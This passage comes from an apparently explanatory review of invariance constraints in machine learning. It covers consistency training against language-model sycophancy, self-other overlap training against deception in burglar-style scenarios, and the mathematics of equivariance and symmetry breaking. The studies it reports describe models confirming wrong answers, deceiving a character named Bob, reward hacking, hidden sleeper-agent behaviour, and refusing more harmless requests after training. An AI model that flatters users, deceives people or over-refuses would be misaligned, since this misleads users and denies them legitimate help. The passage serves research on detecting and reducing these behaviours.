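| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
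| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 percentage points, and only the smallest lost any general knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger commercial model from 2025, benefited much less. Output training helped it a little. The effect of activation training was within the margin of error, and it lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points.

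Using the model's own responses as targets was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. In separate experiments, both versions of consistency training also made models less likely to fulfil harmful requests hidden in role-play or other disguises, though the models sometimes refused more harmless requests too.

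Every suggestion in the sycophancy test was wrong, so a model that ignores users' suggestions altogether would do as well as one that weighs them. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to ignore too much.

### Cues that name the right answer

In October 2026, Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* by training two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 1,213 questions with four methods. The first two were output training and activation training. The third trains the model to have the same attention patterns with and without the cue. The fourth, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option equally often in both cases. All the training cues came before the question, and 239 of them named the right answer.

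All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. On questions it could answer unaided, Gemma switched to the suggested wrong option 49% of the time before training and between 9% and 26% of the time after. Llama's rate fell from 55.5% to between 4% and 35%. The benefit carried over less well to other kinds of cue, such as misleading worked examples or a planted earlier answer.

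To test correct cues, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong unaided and measured how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer. A selective method would mostly preserve this rate. Their standard was that a method should reduce the following of correct cues by at most half as much as it reduces the following of wrong ones. The table gives both reductions in percentage points, averaged over six wordings and four positions in the prompt. The last two columns give the share of wrong-cue following that each method removed at two of those positions.

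| Model and method | Fall, correct cues | Fall, wrong cues | Ratio | Removed, cue first | Removed, cue last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, outputs | 38 | 30 | 1.26 | 95% | 18% |
| Gemma, activations | 31 | 25 | 1.23 | 92% | 9% |
| Gemma, attention | 28 | 21 | 1.32 | 91% | 3% |
| Gemma, rate matching | 42 | 38 | 1.10 | 92% | 38% |
| Llama, outputs | 15 | 4 | 3.55 | 72% | −21% |
| Llama, activations | 25 | 19 | 1.33 | 93% | 7% |
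| Llama, attention | 23 | 17 | 1.36 | 92% | 5% |
| Llama, rate matching | 47 | 38 | 1.24 | 97% | 62% |

No method came near a ratio of 0.5. The outlier of 3.55 arises because output training barely reduced how often Llama followed wrong cues overall. The other ratios, from 1.10 to 1.36, are above 1 because the original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, which left more room for a reduction. Relative to the original rates, the following of correct and wrong cues fell by about the same proportion, so these ratios do not mean that training singles out correct cues.

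A comparison on identical questions supports this. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong unaided and suggested either the right answer or a different wrong answer. Before output training, Gemma followed 62% of the correct suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 6% and 5%.

### Why correct cues lose their influence

All four objectives reach their best value when the cue has no effect. This is easy to see for the three methods that copy responses, activations or attention patterns from the plain prompt. In rate matching, the model answers each question many times. Let p be the share of answers that give the suggested option when the cue is present, and q the share without the cue. Each answer to the prompt with the cue earns the reward

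−(p − q)(y − p),

where y is 1 if it gives the suggested option and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.15 and any other answer earns 0.35, so training lowers p. Once p equals q, every reward is zero and the pressure stops.

These objectives do not depend on whether the suggestion is right. In 144 of the 239 cases where the cue named the right answer, Gemma's recorded response to the plain question disagreed with the cue. Output training therefore taught Gemma to reject those correct suggestions.

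A model should ignore a user's suggestion only if the suggestion carries no information. Suppose the user suggests one of K options and is right with probability r. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its probability for the suggested option by r and its probability for each other option by (1 − r)/(K − 1), then rescale the results to sum to one. With four options and r = 0.25, all the multipliers are equal, so the probabilities don't change.

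If the user is right 80% of the time, the user's suggestion should matter most when the model is unsure. If the model gives A a probability of 40% and the other three options 20% each, it should raise B to 75% when the user suggests B. If it gives A 97% and the others 1% each, it should still give A about 87% after the same suggestion. The model should therefore follow the suggestion on one question and not on the other, which it can't do if it follows a rule of ignoring suggestions.

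Gupta and colleagues used this formula to generate new targets for output training. With r set to 0.8, Gemma's fall for correct cues shrank from 38 to 28 points, but its fall for wrong cues shrank too, from 30 to 19. They also tried targets based on the correct labels, which trained the model to accept a correct suggestion when its own answer was wrong. The effect was still far from selective, with a fall of 24 points for correct cues and 23 for wrong ones.

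So better targets alone did not solve the problem, at least for this method and these models. A small model may be unable to tell when it should trust its own answer. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising result from Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who used cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not they followed the cue. Their models kept their performance when the cue was right. But this method needs correct labels, and consistency training was meant to avoid that need.

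### Moving the cue

The cue's position made a large difference even though its wording was the same. Activation and attention training reduced how often the models followed wrong cues by over 90% when the cue came first, as in training, but by less than 10% when it came last. Output training made Llama follow cues at the end more than it had before training. The models had evidently not learned a general rule that a user's guess is irrelevant.

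Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. On Gemma, it removed only 10% of cue following at the end of the prompt, after a correction for the model's bias toward answering D. Without the correction, it seemed fairly robust there too, because the model had come to answer D on 54% of plain test questions. A model that answers D regardless of the cue seems to ignore every cue toward another letter.

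When training included cues in all four positions, output training also helped on both models when the cue came at the end of the prompt. On Llama, this change halved the benefit when the cue came first, and correct cues still lost their influence.

The trained models also still used the part of the network that carries a cue's influence to the answer. Earlier work by the same group had traced this influence to a few attention heads, which are units that move information from one token to another. Some of these heads read the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on to the answer. In cases where trained models still followed a wrong cue, Gupta and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with their values from the plain prompt. This corrected 84% to 91% of the errors on Gemma and 60% to 81% on Llama, much as in the original models. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected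 at most 12%.

For activation and attention training, most of the change was in earlier layers, which seem to pass a weaker signal to these heads. Copying the trained attention weights from either of two blocks of earlier layers into the original model reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying those from the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Irpan and colleagues had found signs that output and activation training work differently inside the model, since output training moved the activations on the two prompts further apart. Both findings can be true, because methods that change a network differently may still leave the same heads in place.

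These experiments cover models with 2 and 8 billion parameters that answer with a single letter, unlike current frontier models, which write out their reasoning. Output training and rate matching were both designed for written reasoning, so the experiments may understate what these methods can do. But the loss of correct cues is probably not limited to models this small. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on a target equivalent to output training's and found that they also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

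### Models that are already sycophantic

Consistency training uses the model's own behaviour as the target, so if the model already behaves badly on plain prompts, the training gives it no better behaviour to learn. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately produced such models by fine-tuning on conversations in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

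Activation training made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Output training raised it by an average of 10.0 points, but sycophancy fell in seven of the 20 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' behaviour before training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain prompts without sycophancy, whereas Africa and Mani's often showed the unwanted behaviour in response to plain prompts.

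This explains why training didn't reduce sycophancy better than it explains the increase, because a model that copies its own behaviour should stay about as sycophantic as it was. The published example of a plain prompt also only asks for a greatest common divisor, so it contains no claim for the model to agree with. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit that survives changes to the prompt, and that pressure towards consistency therefore strengthens it. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, varies more from one response to the next. Activation training reduced it by 55.2 points and output training by 48.5.

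The danger seems smaller for models already trained as assistants. In Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the versions without assistant training and lowered it by 0.2 points in those with it. Africa and Mani still recommend safety tests before and after consistency training, because the protection may vary between models.

### Self-other overlap

A related method changes who a prompt is about. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) train a model to represent itself and others alike. The idea comes from empathy research, which found that extreme altruists have more similar brain responses to their own distress and other people's. Misleading itself would serve no purpose for a model, so one that processes another person's situation as it does its own may deceive that person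 less.

The training data are pairs of prompts. One prompt begins "You have the goal of stealing" some item and includes a question about which room the model would suggest to itself. The other is the same except that "Bob" replaces "you" and "yourself". Training minimises the mean squared difference between the activations on the two prompts at one layer, without specifying what the model should answer.

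In the main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. One of two rooms contains it and the other contains something cheap, but only the model knows which is which. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model deceives him if it recommends the room with the cheap object. Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the models on two scenarios they had not used in training, a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which all three models originally deceived Bob at least 98% of the time.

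| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference, so the training had an effect that a simple instruction did not. That effect carried over well to the new scenarios in the two larger models but poorly in Mistral. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives different rates for Mistral, 95.2% before training and 15.9% after, so the starting rate may depend heavily on details of the test.

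One objection is that many useful tasks require models to distinguish themselves from others. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still do this after training. In their scenario, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to state where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma answered perfectly, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by about 5% for the two larger models but not for Mistral.

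A more serious objection is that the burglar test may not measure honesty, because the honest answer is also the room the model would choose for itself. A model that learned to treat "suggest a room to Bob" like "suggest a room to yourself" could name that room without any general tendency to tell the truth. If Bob asked for the cheap object instead, the two explanations would predict different answers.

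Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method in a simple simulated game. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring a second agent to the wrong one. After overlap training, the first agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the game still rewarded deception. The result is useful evidence from outside language models, but the game allows only one form of deception.

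Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that both settings are simplified, and that a model might deceive itself or learn to match only the particular phrases used in training. They propose testing self-other overlap on sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to hide an unwanted behaviour until a trigger appears. That would be a harder test, because the model would have learned to conceal its behaviour rather than being prompted to play a thief. Africa and Mani mention self-other overlap as a related method, but did not include it among the seven they tested.

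## What invariance constraints cannot express

Consistency training taught language models to ignore users' suggestions, but not to recognise which suggestions were correct. The models' small size may explain part of this failure. The rest would affect a learner of any size, because an invariance constraint can express only some of what a designer may want.

### Every invariant function has an opposite

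An invariance constraint determines which inputs must get the same output, but not what that output should be. If f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g, and r is any rule for relabelling the outputs, then r(f(gx)) = r(f(x)), so the relabelled function is invariant too. With two possible outputs and K orbits, each orbit can have either output, which gives 2^K invariant functions. Swapping the two outputs turns each function into its opposite, which is also invariant.

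For the ten-bit strings, the 2,048 order-blind functions form 1,024 such pairs. Majority, for example, is paired with the function that outputs yes when five or fewer bits are ones. A single labelled string rules out one function in every pair, leaving 1,024.

Equivariance also leaves the sign of a model's predicted forces undetermined. If the forces rotate with the molecule, so do the same forces with their signs reversed, although these would push the atoms towards higher energy instead of lower. Only the training data distinguish the two. Similarly, the consistency rule for truth probes did not single out truth, since for any yes/no property of the questions, some probe satisfied the rule perfectly.

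*Moral gauge theory*, a self-described speculative forum post, proposes an invariance for the values of AI systems. Developers often train a reward function on many people's ratings, which averages over their moral disagreements. The post expresses doubt that such an average will give good results in situations unlike the training data. It suggests treating each moral framework as a coordinate system and building the reward from a quantity that is the same in all of them. The idea comes from gauge symmetries in physics, which are changes of description that leave every measurable quantity unchanged.

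If a reward R is the same in every framework, then so is −R, and a system that maximised −R would seek out the actions to which R gives the lowest values. A reward of zero for every action is also invariant.

Suppose two moral theories each judge an action right or wrong, and the reward must stay the same if the theories swap places. The four possible pairs of verdicts fall into three orbits: both theories approve, both condemn, or they disagree. So 2^3 = 8 yes/no rewards satisfy this constraint. One approves only the actions both theories approve, and its opposite approves all other actions, including those both condemn. The symmetry also doesn't determine the reward when the theories disagree, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

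With some symmetry groups, the reward cannot distinguish good from bad. The post uses φ for the moral score of a piece of text and borrows its equations from electromagnetism, where the symmetry multiplies a field φ by e^(iα) for any angle α. Setting α = π turns φ into −φ, so an invariant quantity such as |φ|² is the same for scores of 1 and −1. Comparing two texts can still show that their scores have opposite signs, but not which text is the good one.

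The proposal leaves the choice of symmetry group open and acknowledges that nobody knows the correct symmetries or how to implement the idea. Its equations also contain a separate term for moral principles, which would have to determine everything the symmetry does not. A more modest suggestion is to treat a reward that changes with the moral framework as a warning sign. This could expose some bad rewards, but a constant or reversed reward would pass the test.

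### An equivariant function keeps the symmetries of its input

The output of an equivariant function has at least as much symmetry as its input. If a transformation g leaves the input unchanged, so that gx = x, then

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x),

and g leaves the output unchanged too. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, trace this principle to the physicist Pierre Curie, who stated an early version in 1894.

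*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) illustrates the problem with the energy curve U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 = (x² − 1)², which has its two lowest points at x = 1 and x = −1. Reflection about zero leaves the curve unchanged, so a reflection-equivariant network that is given this curve and asked for a lowest point must output a number equal to its own negative. The only such number is 0, where the curve has a local maximum.

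Nearly symmetric inputs can also cause trouble. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that if changing the input changes the output by at most k times as much, then

‖g f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ k ‖gx − x‖.

Suppose a slight tilt makes the valley near x = 1 the lower one, and reflecting the input changes it by 0.01. The correct answer and its mirror image are about 2 apart, so k must be at least about 200. A network that smooths out small differences in its input could not give the correct answer.

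Kaba and Ravanbakhsh argue that exactly symmetric inputs matter in practice, because many real inputs are discrete and physical data often favour symmetric arrangements. If the inputs are vectors of continuous random numbers and the group is finite, exactly symmetric ones typically have probability zero, but the ReLU activation can still create symmetry inside a network by turning different negative numbers into zeros.

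In a ring of six identical points, each linked to its two neighbours, every point has the same surroundings. A network that ignores the order in which the points are listed must therefore give all six the same features. If a later step predicts links from pairs of features, it makes the same prediction for all 15 pairs of points, although only six are linked.

### The titanium crystal

This limit can trap a simulation in an unstable structure. At high temperatures, titanium forms a body-centred cubic (BCC) crystal, with atoms at the corners and in the centre of each cube. At low temperatures, a hexagonal structure is more stable. Calculations that ignore atomic motion also predict that the hexagonal structure is more stable and that BCC is unstable.

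A program that searches for a crystal's stable structure can move the atoms and reshape the cell. In a perfect BCC crystal, rotating the cube about an atom by any of its symmetries leaves that atom's surroundings unchanged. An equivariant model must therefore predict a force on the atom that all these rotations leave unchanged, and only a zero force meets that condition. The predicted stress must be equal along all three axes, so the cell can grow or shrink but cannot change shape. As Bigi and colleagues explain, a search that starts from BCC therefore cannot break that symmetry.

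The unconstrained model, PET, predicted slightly different stresses in different directions. This started a large deformation, and the crystal settled close to a face-centred cubic structure. Averaging the predictions over rotations and inversions reduced the asymmetry but only delayed the deformation.

The example is weaker evidence against equivariance than it may seem. By the same proof, the true forces in a perfect BCC crystal are zero and the true stress is equal in all directions. The equivariant model is therefore right on both points, and PET escaped because of a small error. That error did not lead to the hexagonal structure, and it slightly distorted that structure when a search started from it.

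An equivariant model can still reveal that the body-centred cubic (BCC) structure is unstable if the researcher calculates how the forces respond to small displacements, because symmetry does not require those responses to be stabilising. Randomly displacing the atoms and slightly stretching the cell would then let the search move away from BCC.

### Ways to break a symmetry

The right remedy depends on where the asymmetry comes from. Xie and Smidt use magnetic materials to distinguish two cases. In a strong external magnetic field, small regions of the material line up with the field. If the model's input leaves out the field, the assumption that all directions are alike is wrong. Without a field, each region is still magnetized in some direction, but all directions are equally likely.

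In the first case, the designer can turn the hard constraint into a soft bias. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) does this by giving each rotated copy of a filter its own adjustable weight. The weights start equal, which makes the layer equivariant, and become unequal in training if the data break the symmetry. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a training method that loosens only the constraints too strict for the data.

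These methods don't help in the second case. Suppose half the training examples for the curve with two valleys give the answer 1 and half give −1. The data are then symmetric, so nothing in them favours unequal weights. A network that minimises squared error still outputs the average, 0.

For this case, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh define relaxed equivariance, which lets a function return any one of the outputs that the input's own symmetries connect, so here it may return either 1 or −1. They show how to construct network layers with this property but do not test them. They also warn that the construction could require a lot of computation for large groups. Xie and Smidt add that the approach provides no way to sample all the valid answers.

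Another remedy is randomness. The simplest version adds noise to the input, which almost certainly destroys its exact symmetry, and then applies an ordinary equivariant network. But Kaba and Ravanbakhsh's inequality implies that a smooth network needs a lot of noise, which could make the network less accurate.

Xie and Smidt instead give the network a second input, chosen at random from a set designed for the symmetry. For the curve with two valleys, this input b could be 1 or −1 and change sign under reflection. The function f(U, b) = b is then equivariant and returns each valley half the time. Their method assumes that a program can detect the symmetries of the inputs and outputs.

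The choice of set takes care. Suppose the task is to pick a corner of a triangular prism, and the second input includes an arrow towards one corner of the triangle. A half-turn about the prism's long axis leaves its symmetries unchanged, but the same arrow now points to the middle of one of the triangle's edges. A set that depends only on the symmetries must therefore be the same for both positions.

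*Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* describes a related method in which the probability distribution over outputs is equivariant, but a single output need not share the input's symmetries. The paper reports significant improvements in generating graphs and modelling grids of magnetic spins. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) considers using the second input to supply an object's orientation, which could help with collections such as ModelNet40, where orientation is a clue to the category.

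### A wrong symmetry sets a minimum error

Turning a printed 6 upside down produces a 9. A network that is invariant to half-turns must give both images the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, and each image of a 6 is as likely as the 9 produced by turning it. The 6s and 9s then make up 20% of the images, and the network mislabels at least half of them, so its error rate is at least 10% however much data it is trained on.

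Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a general version. An invariant network gives every input in an orbit the same label, and the best choice is the orbit's most probable label. All other inputs in the orbit are errors, so

error ≥ Σ [P(orbit) − P(inputs in the orbit with its most probable label)],

where the sum is over all orbits. The 38% error for an order-blind learner of "the first bit is 1" is an example of this bound.

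When an invariant model predicts a number, it must give the same value for every input in an orbit, and the value that minimizes squared error is the target's average over that orbit. The model's mean squared error is therefore at least the target's variance within each orbit, averaged over orbits by probability. If an orbit consists of two equally likely inputs with true values 3 and 7, the best invariant prediction is 5, with a squared error of 4. A similar bound holds for equivariant predictions if the true outputs are first turned back to a common orientation.

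Wang and colleagues compared a conventional convolutional network with one that is invariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. The ceiling in the table comes from their bound, on the assumption that the unavoidable errors are split evenly between 6s and 9s.

| Digits and network | All digits | 2 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, conventional | 96.6% | 97.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
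| Printed, invariant | 92.5% | 96.9% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Printed, ceiling for an invariant network | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Handwritten, conventional | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.2% | 91.8% | 93.7% | 95.3% |

The invariant network's accuracy on printed digits exceeded the ceiling by 2.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network could tell a rotated 9 from a 6 in some fonts because the two differ slightly. The ceiling applies only if the transformed image also occurs with a different label. Handwritten 6s and rotated 9s differ more, and the network lost less accuracy on them. But it lost almost seven points on handwritten 2s, which can look like 5s when flipped. Calculating the minimum error beforehand requires knowing how often each input and label occurs, which Wang and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

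Imposing a symmetry can also hurt learning when the transformed inputs never occur in the data. Suppose the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have the label +, while (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have the label −. The sign of the third coordinate determines the label, but a linear classifier that is invariant to changing that sign must ignore the third coordinate. No straight line separates the labels in the other two coordinates, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right. A more flexible network could still learn the labels, but the symmetry would make the task harder, as the wrong rotation did in Adly's control.

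### Requirements that depend on other facts

A transformation may matter for one task but not another. Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations of two tasks. In the first, a robot stacks a green triangle on a blue cube. If the scene flips from left to right, the correct movements flip too. In the second, the robot always pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, so the correct movements don't flip with the scene.

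A network equivariant to this flip cannot distinguish left from right, so on the sorting task it can do no better than chance. If stacking makes up a share c of the tasks, the network's success rate is at most c + (1 − c)/2, which is 75% for an even mixture. The measured rates closely matched this limit. Wang and colleagues then coloured the two sides of the workspace different shades of grey so the equivariant network could learn to tell them apart. It succeeded in 71.5% of sorting trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network.

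Sometimes the designer can restore the symmetry by adding an input. Suppose the robot also receives the instruction "red goes left", which becomes "red goes right" when the scene flips. The correct movements now flip too, so equivariance is the right constraint.

A user's hint about a multiple-choice question is harder to handle with invariance, because the prompt doesn't show whether the hint is correct. A question with four options has five possible prompts, one without a hint and one for each suggested answer. Full invariance puts all five in the same orbit, so the model must ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones. A designer could instead use a group that exchanges only the prompts with wrong hints and the prompt without one, but defining this group requires knowing the correct answer.

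Any requirement that certain inputs get the same output can be written as invariance to a group that exchanges exactly those inputs. Rotation is useful because a designer can describe it for every molecule with a short formula, without knowing the molecules' energies, but no such formula is available for exchanging only wrong hints.

### What richer constraints add

Causal constraints can specify which changes should affect the output and in what direction. For example, adding irrelevant words to a chatbot's answer should leave its reward unchanged, while correcting a factual error should raise it. A constant or reversed reward fails the second requirement. But a person has to decide which changes are irrelevant and which are improvements. Methods that compare environments require less detailed input, because they use only a suitable division of the data.

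Logical constraints can connect statements even when no simple transformation turns one into another. The rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values still allows a labelling with true and false swapped throughout. The rule that "A and B" is true only when both A and B are true can exclude the swapped version. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Swapping all three labels makes A false, B true and "A and B" true, which violates the rule.

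Even so, logic leaves most of the options open, as it did for the truth probes. Someone also has to specify how the statements are related, which is easy for "A and B" but harder for ordinary sentences whose meanings overlap.

Constraints on internal computation can distinguish models that compute the same answers in different ways. In the diamond example, a constraint on how a reporter computes its answers might separate the direct translator from the human simulator. But whoever writes the constraint needs to know which internal quantities a good model should use, and the counterexamples to the proposed penalties show how difficult this is.

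### Learning can remain hard

Even a correct symmetry does not ensure that training can find the right function. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves this for learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives that function's average value, with an error of up to τ, rather than seeing individual examples.

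Gradient descent fits this description because each gradient is an average over the data. If N(x) is the network's output and y is the label, the gradient of half the squared error is

E[N(x)∇N(x)] − E[y∇N(x)].

The first term does not involve the labels, and the second measures how strongly the labels correlate with functions already available to the learner. If a class contains many functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another, each query gives little information about which one is the target.

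For yes/no functions on equally likely bit strings, Kiani and colleagues show that learning every function with a given symmetry takes at least

τ² / (2q)

queries, where q is the probability that two random strings fall in the same orbit. For all reorderings of 100 bits, q is about 1/18, so the bound is trivial. For cyclic shifts, which move bits along and bring those that pass the end back to the start, an orbit has at most 100 strings and q is at most 100/2^100. With τ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 6 × 10^25 queries. Without any symmetry, the bound is 100 times larger, so here the saving is again at most |G|.

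Learning every function that respects cyclic shifts would also take an enormous number of examples, so this bound alone does not show that computation is the obstacle. Kiani and colleagues' results for graph neural networks better separate the difficulty of computation from the need for many examples. These networks process points and the links between them, and are invariant to the order of the points. In the hard task, the target function counts the points with no outgoing links, with one, with two, and so on, then outputs whether the sum of a hidden selection of these counts is odd or even. A small graph neural network can compute this function, but the number of queries needed to learn the whole class of such functions grows faster than any power of the number of points.

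Kiani and colleagues trained a large graph neural network on 225 random graphs with 15 points each, and it could not fit even these training examples. A shortage of data does not explain the failure. For 15 points there are at most 2^17 = 131,072 possible target functions, so by the guarantee used for the ten-bit strings, 148 random graphs contain enough information for 10% error at 95% confidence. A program given the form of the target could find a suitable selection of counts by solving linear equations in which only remainders after division by 2 matter.

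A convolutional network failed differently on another hard task with 50 inputs and 500 training examples. It fitted the training examples but predicted new ones poorly.

Some other invariant functions are easier to learn with a different algorithm. One example is a polynomial of degree d with only a few terms in the absolute values of n inputs, which stays the same when the inputs change sign. An algorithm that uses only correlations with the labels needs a number of queries that grows as n^d to learn it to a small error. Kiani and colleagues show that an algorithm that can also query other functions of the labels needs only about n² log n queries if the number of terms and the degree stay fixed.

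All these lower bounds concern the worst case. They show that no method of the specified kind can efficiently learn every function in the class, but the functions people want to learn may not be among the hard ones. Since symmetric networks often succeed in practice, Kiani and colleagues conclude that any guarantee of efficient learning will need further assumptions about the target functions or the biases of training.
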